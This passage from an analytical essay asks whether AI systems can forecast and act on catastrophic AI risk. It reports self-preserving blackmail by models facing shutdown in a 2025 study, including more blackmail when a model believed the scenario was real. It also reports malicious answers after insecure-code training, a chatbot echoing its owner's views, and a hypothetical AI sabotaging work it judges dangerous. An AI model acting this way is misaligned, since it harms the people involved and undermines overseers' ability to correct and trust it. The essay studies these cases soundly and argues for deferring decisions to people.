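2 × (0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0014

Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.02 to the expected Brier score, about 15 times as much as the eightfold error about extinction. A model trained to minimise its Brier score would therefore learn to fix the 60% forecast long before the extinction forecast, although the extinction error is much more serious.

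A logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus uses, penalises these two errors almost equally (0.019 and 0.020). So developers can avoid the problem by choosing a different score, if they also have enough questions about unlikely events. Out of 1,000 events with a true chance of 0.38%, about four will happen, compared with 30 if the chance is 3%, and a model could learn from that difference. It would then be well calibrated about rare events in general. But it would still have to settle the question that divides people who disagree about the risk, which is which rare events AI catastrophe resembles.

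Tournaments can also encourage habits that do harm elsewhere. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the prizewinning bot makers in autumn 2025 stopped their bots from giving very high or very low probabilities, and that these makers scored better than the other winners. The limit is sensible in a tournament, because a single confident mistake can erase a season's gains. But a bot that never goes below 2% can't give a risk a probability of one in 1,000.

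An optimist could reply that some long-run questions may be easier in principle than they look. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts football matches, which leagues deliberately keep even, with the question of whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be almost certain of the answer to the jobs question. The same could be true of some technical questions about risk, such as whether a particular training method gives AI systems goals their developers didn't intend. A system that understood training much better than people do could answer that correctly without having seen a catastrophe.

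It is less plausible that a smarter AI system would judge the overall risk correctly, because that risk depends on what governments and companies decide, and they may decide differently after reading the forecast. A decision-maker needs to know how the risk would change if, for example, a company released a certain system or held it back. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists answering such conditional questions among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. The answers are hard to score because only one of the two options happens.

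A much more capable system would probably estimate catastrophic risk better than people do, because it could work through more evidence and make fewer mistakes. We don't know how much better, and we can't infer that from a good record on quarterly forecasting questions.

### Knowing the odds and minding them

Suppose a system's estimate is exactly right, and a project has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Whether to go ahead depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good success would be. If success is worth 1 and the catastrophe costs L, the expected value is

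0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × L

which is positive when L is below 99 and negative when it is above. A system that counts the catastrophe as 50 times as bad as success is good will go ahead, and one that counts it as 1,000 times as bad will stop. They agree about every fact, and a better forecast won't bring them together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent system to weigh catastrophic risk correctly. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent system could want only to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated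 goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits easily with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he was right, a system could learn everything about human suffering and still have no wish to prevent it.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view. Some think there are moral truths that any fully rational being would recognise and be moved by, in which case a superintelligent system should discover that killing everyone is wrong and refrain. Derek Parfit gave the example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preferences are consistent, but Parfit thought them plainly irrational. Bostrom's answer is that his thesis is about intelligence, not about rationality in this rich sense. Even if Parfit is right, the man could be a superb planner on every day of the week. Someone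 who wants to rule out a dangerous superintelligence has to show that skill at planning brings the richer kind of rationality with it, and pointing to moral truths doesn't show that. (The truths might also not be the ones we hope for.)

In a 2022 article, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that AI will far surpass us, they are talking about general intelligence like our own, which includes the ability to question one's goals. When they claim that the resulting system could have any goal at all, they are talking only about skill in choosing means to a goal. But a system with general intelligence could surely also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

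A smarter system could surely ask whether its goal is a good one, but it would need some standard to judge by. If it cared only about digits of pi, it would judge the goal of computing them excellent. People revise their goals partly because they have many others, such as sympathy, pride and a wish to justify themselves to friends, which can come into conflict with one another. A system with a similar mixture might well reason its way to a better goal, but that would be because of what it cared about to begin with, not because of its intelligence alone. Müller and Cannon are right that the step from one sense of "intelligence" to the other needs an argument, but a system that is intelligent only in the narrower sense could still be very dangerous.

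A more practical complaint is that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Developers shape an AI system's goals by training it on an enormous amount of human writing and then rewarding considerate answers, so capability and decent values may tend to develop together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole idea of AI as something like a separate species, and cite Bostrom's paper as an example of it.

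This is a good reason not to treat the thesis as a prediction of disaster, but it gives no reason to expect capability itself to produce good values. In one experiment, a little narrow training changed the values a model expressed far more than its abilities, which suggests that values and capability are only loosely connected. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, none of which contained anything about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humanity. The original model almost never gave malicious answers to the same questions.

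### From weighing to acting

A system could estimate a risk correctly, express the right concern about it and still do the wrong thing. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Most of the models often blackmailed him. Some wrote in their reasoning that this would be unethical, then did it anyway. The scenarios were contrived to leave few other options, and the models are now old.

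It also isn't obvious what the correct action would be. A system that thought a project had a 10% chance of killing everyone could warn its developers, refuse to help or sabotage the work. Sabotage looks justified if the estimate is right, but the system may be mistaken, and so may others like it. Suppose 20 independent systems assess a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must intervene. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, which lowers the chance that any of them intervenes but means that more would act at once if they did.

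There is therefore a strong case for AI systems reporting their estimates and reasons and leaving the decision to people. Those people then have to believe a warning and be willing to lose something by acting on it, so good judgement by the AI isn't enough.

### Is a model's opinion evidence?

If a chatbot gives an argument for its estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, people can check that argument as they would anyone else's. The estimate alone is much less useful, because many things besides evidence about the risk can change it.

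The wording of the question can affect a model's forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the task was framed as writing a story, even with the same news articles. Instructions that the user never sees can also matter. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is excellent advice for forecasting next month's petrol price, but on catastrophic risk from AI, sceptics start from this premise and worried people dispute it. A model that follows the instruction therefore starts from the sceptics' side.

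Training has a deeper influence. A model first gets its opinions about AI risk from what people have written about it, so its answer partly repeats the human debate. Developers then adjust how it discusses controversial subjects. The experiment with insecure code shows that even training on an unrelated task can turn a friendly assistant into one that talks of enslaving people, without any change in the actual danger.

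A developer's interests could also affect the answer. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had looked for what the company or Musk might have said so that it could match their views, and changed the model's instructions. The same year, Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, and found that some favoured their own developer's products. Neither case concerns catastrophic risk, and a company might gain from a model that sounds either worried or calm. Researchers could test for this bias directly by describing the same safety record to a model several times, attributing it sometimes to the model's developer and sometimes to a rival, and comparing the risk estimates.

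Asking more models doesn't help much, because they are trained on much of the same text and can share its mistakes. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26.

There is some evidence that a model has inside knowledge of how AI systems like itself would behave. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and each did so better than a different model trained on the same record of its behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky gambles, without describing the preference in words, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers.

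But this self-knowledge is still limited. Binder's models failed to predict their own behavior on more complicated tasks. In 2025, Casey Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and all the models were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

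A model will probably find it even harder to predict its own behavior under temptation, because that behavior can depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. In Lynch's study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it had written that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it had written that it was a test. A model asked calmly in a chat whether it would ever blackmail anyone might sincerely say no and be wrong.

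People can check such a denial within days, unlike an estimate for 2100. Researchers could ask a model how often it will cheat in a set of workplace tasks, run the tasks, and compare. If it predicted 1% and cheated in 8% of runs, people would have good reason to distrust its assurances about larger dangers. If its predictions were repeatedly right, including about its own failings, those assurances would deserve more weight, though its record would still cover only situations that people had been able to set up and observe.
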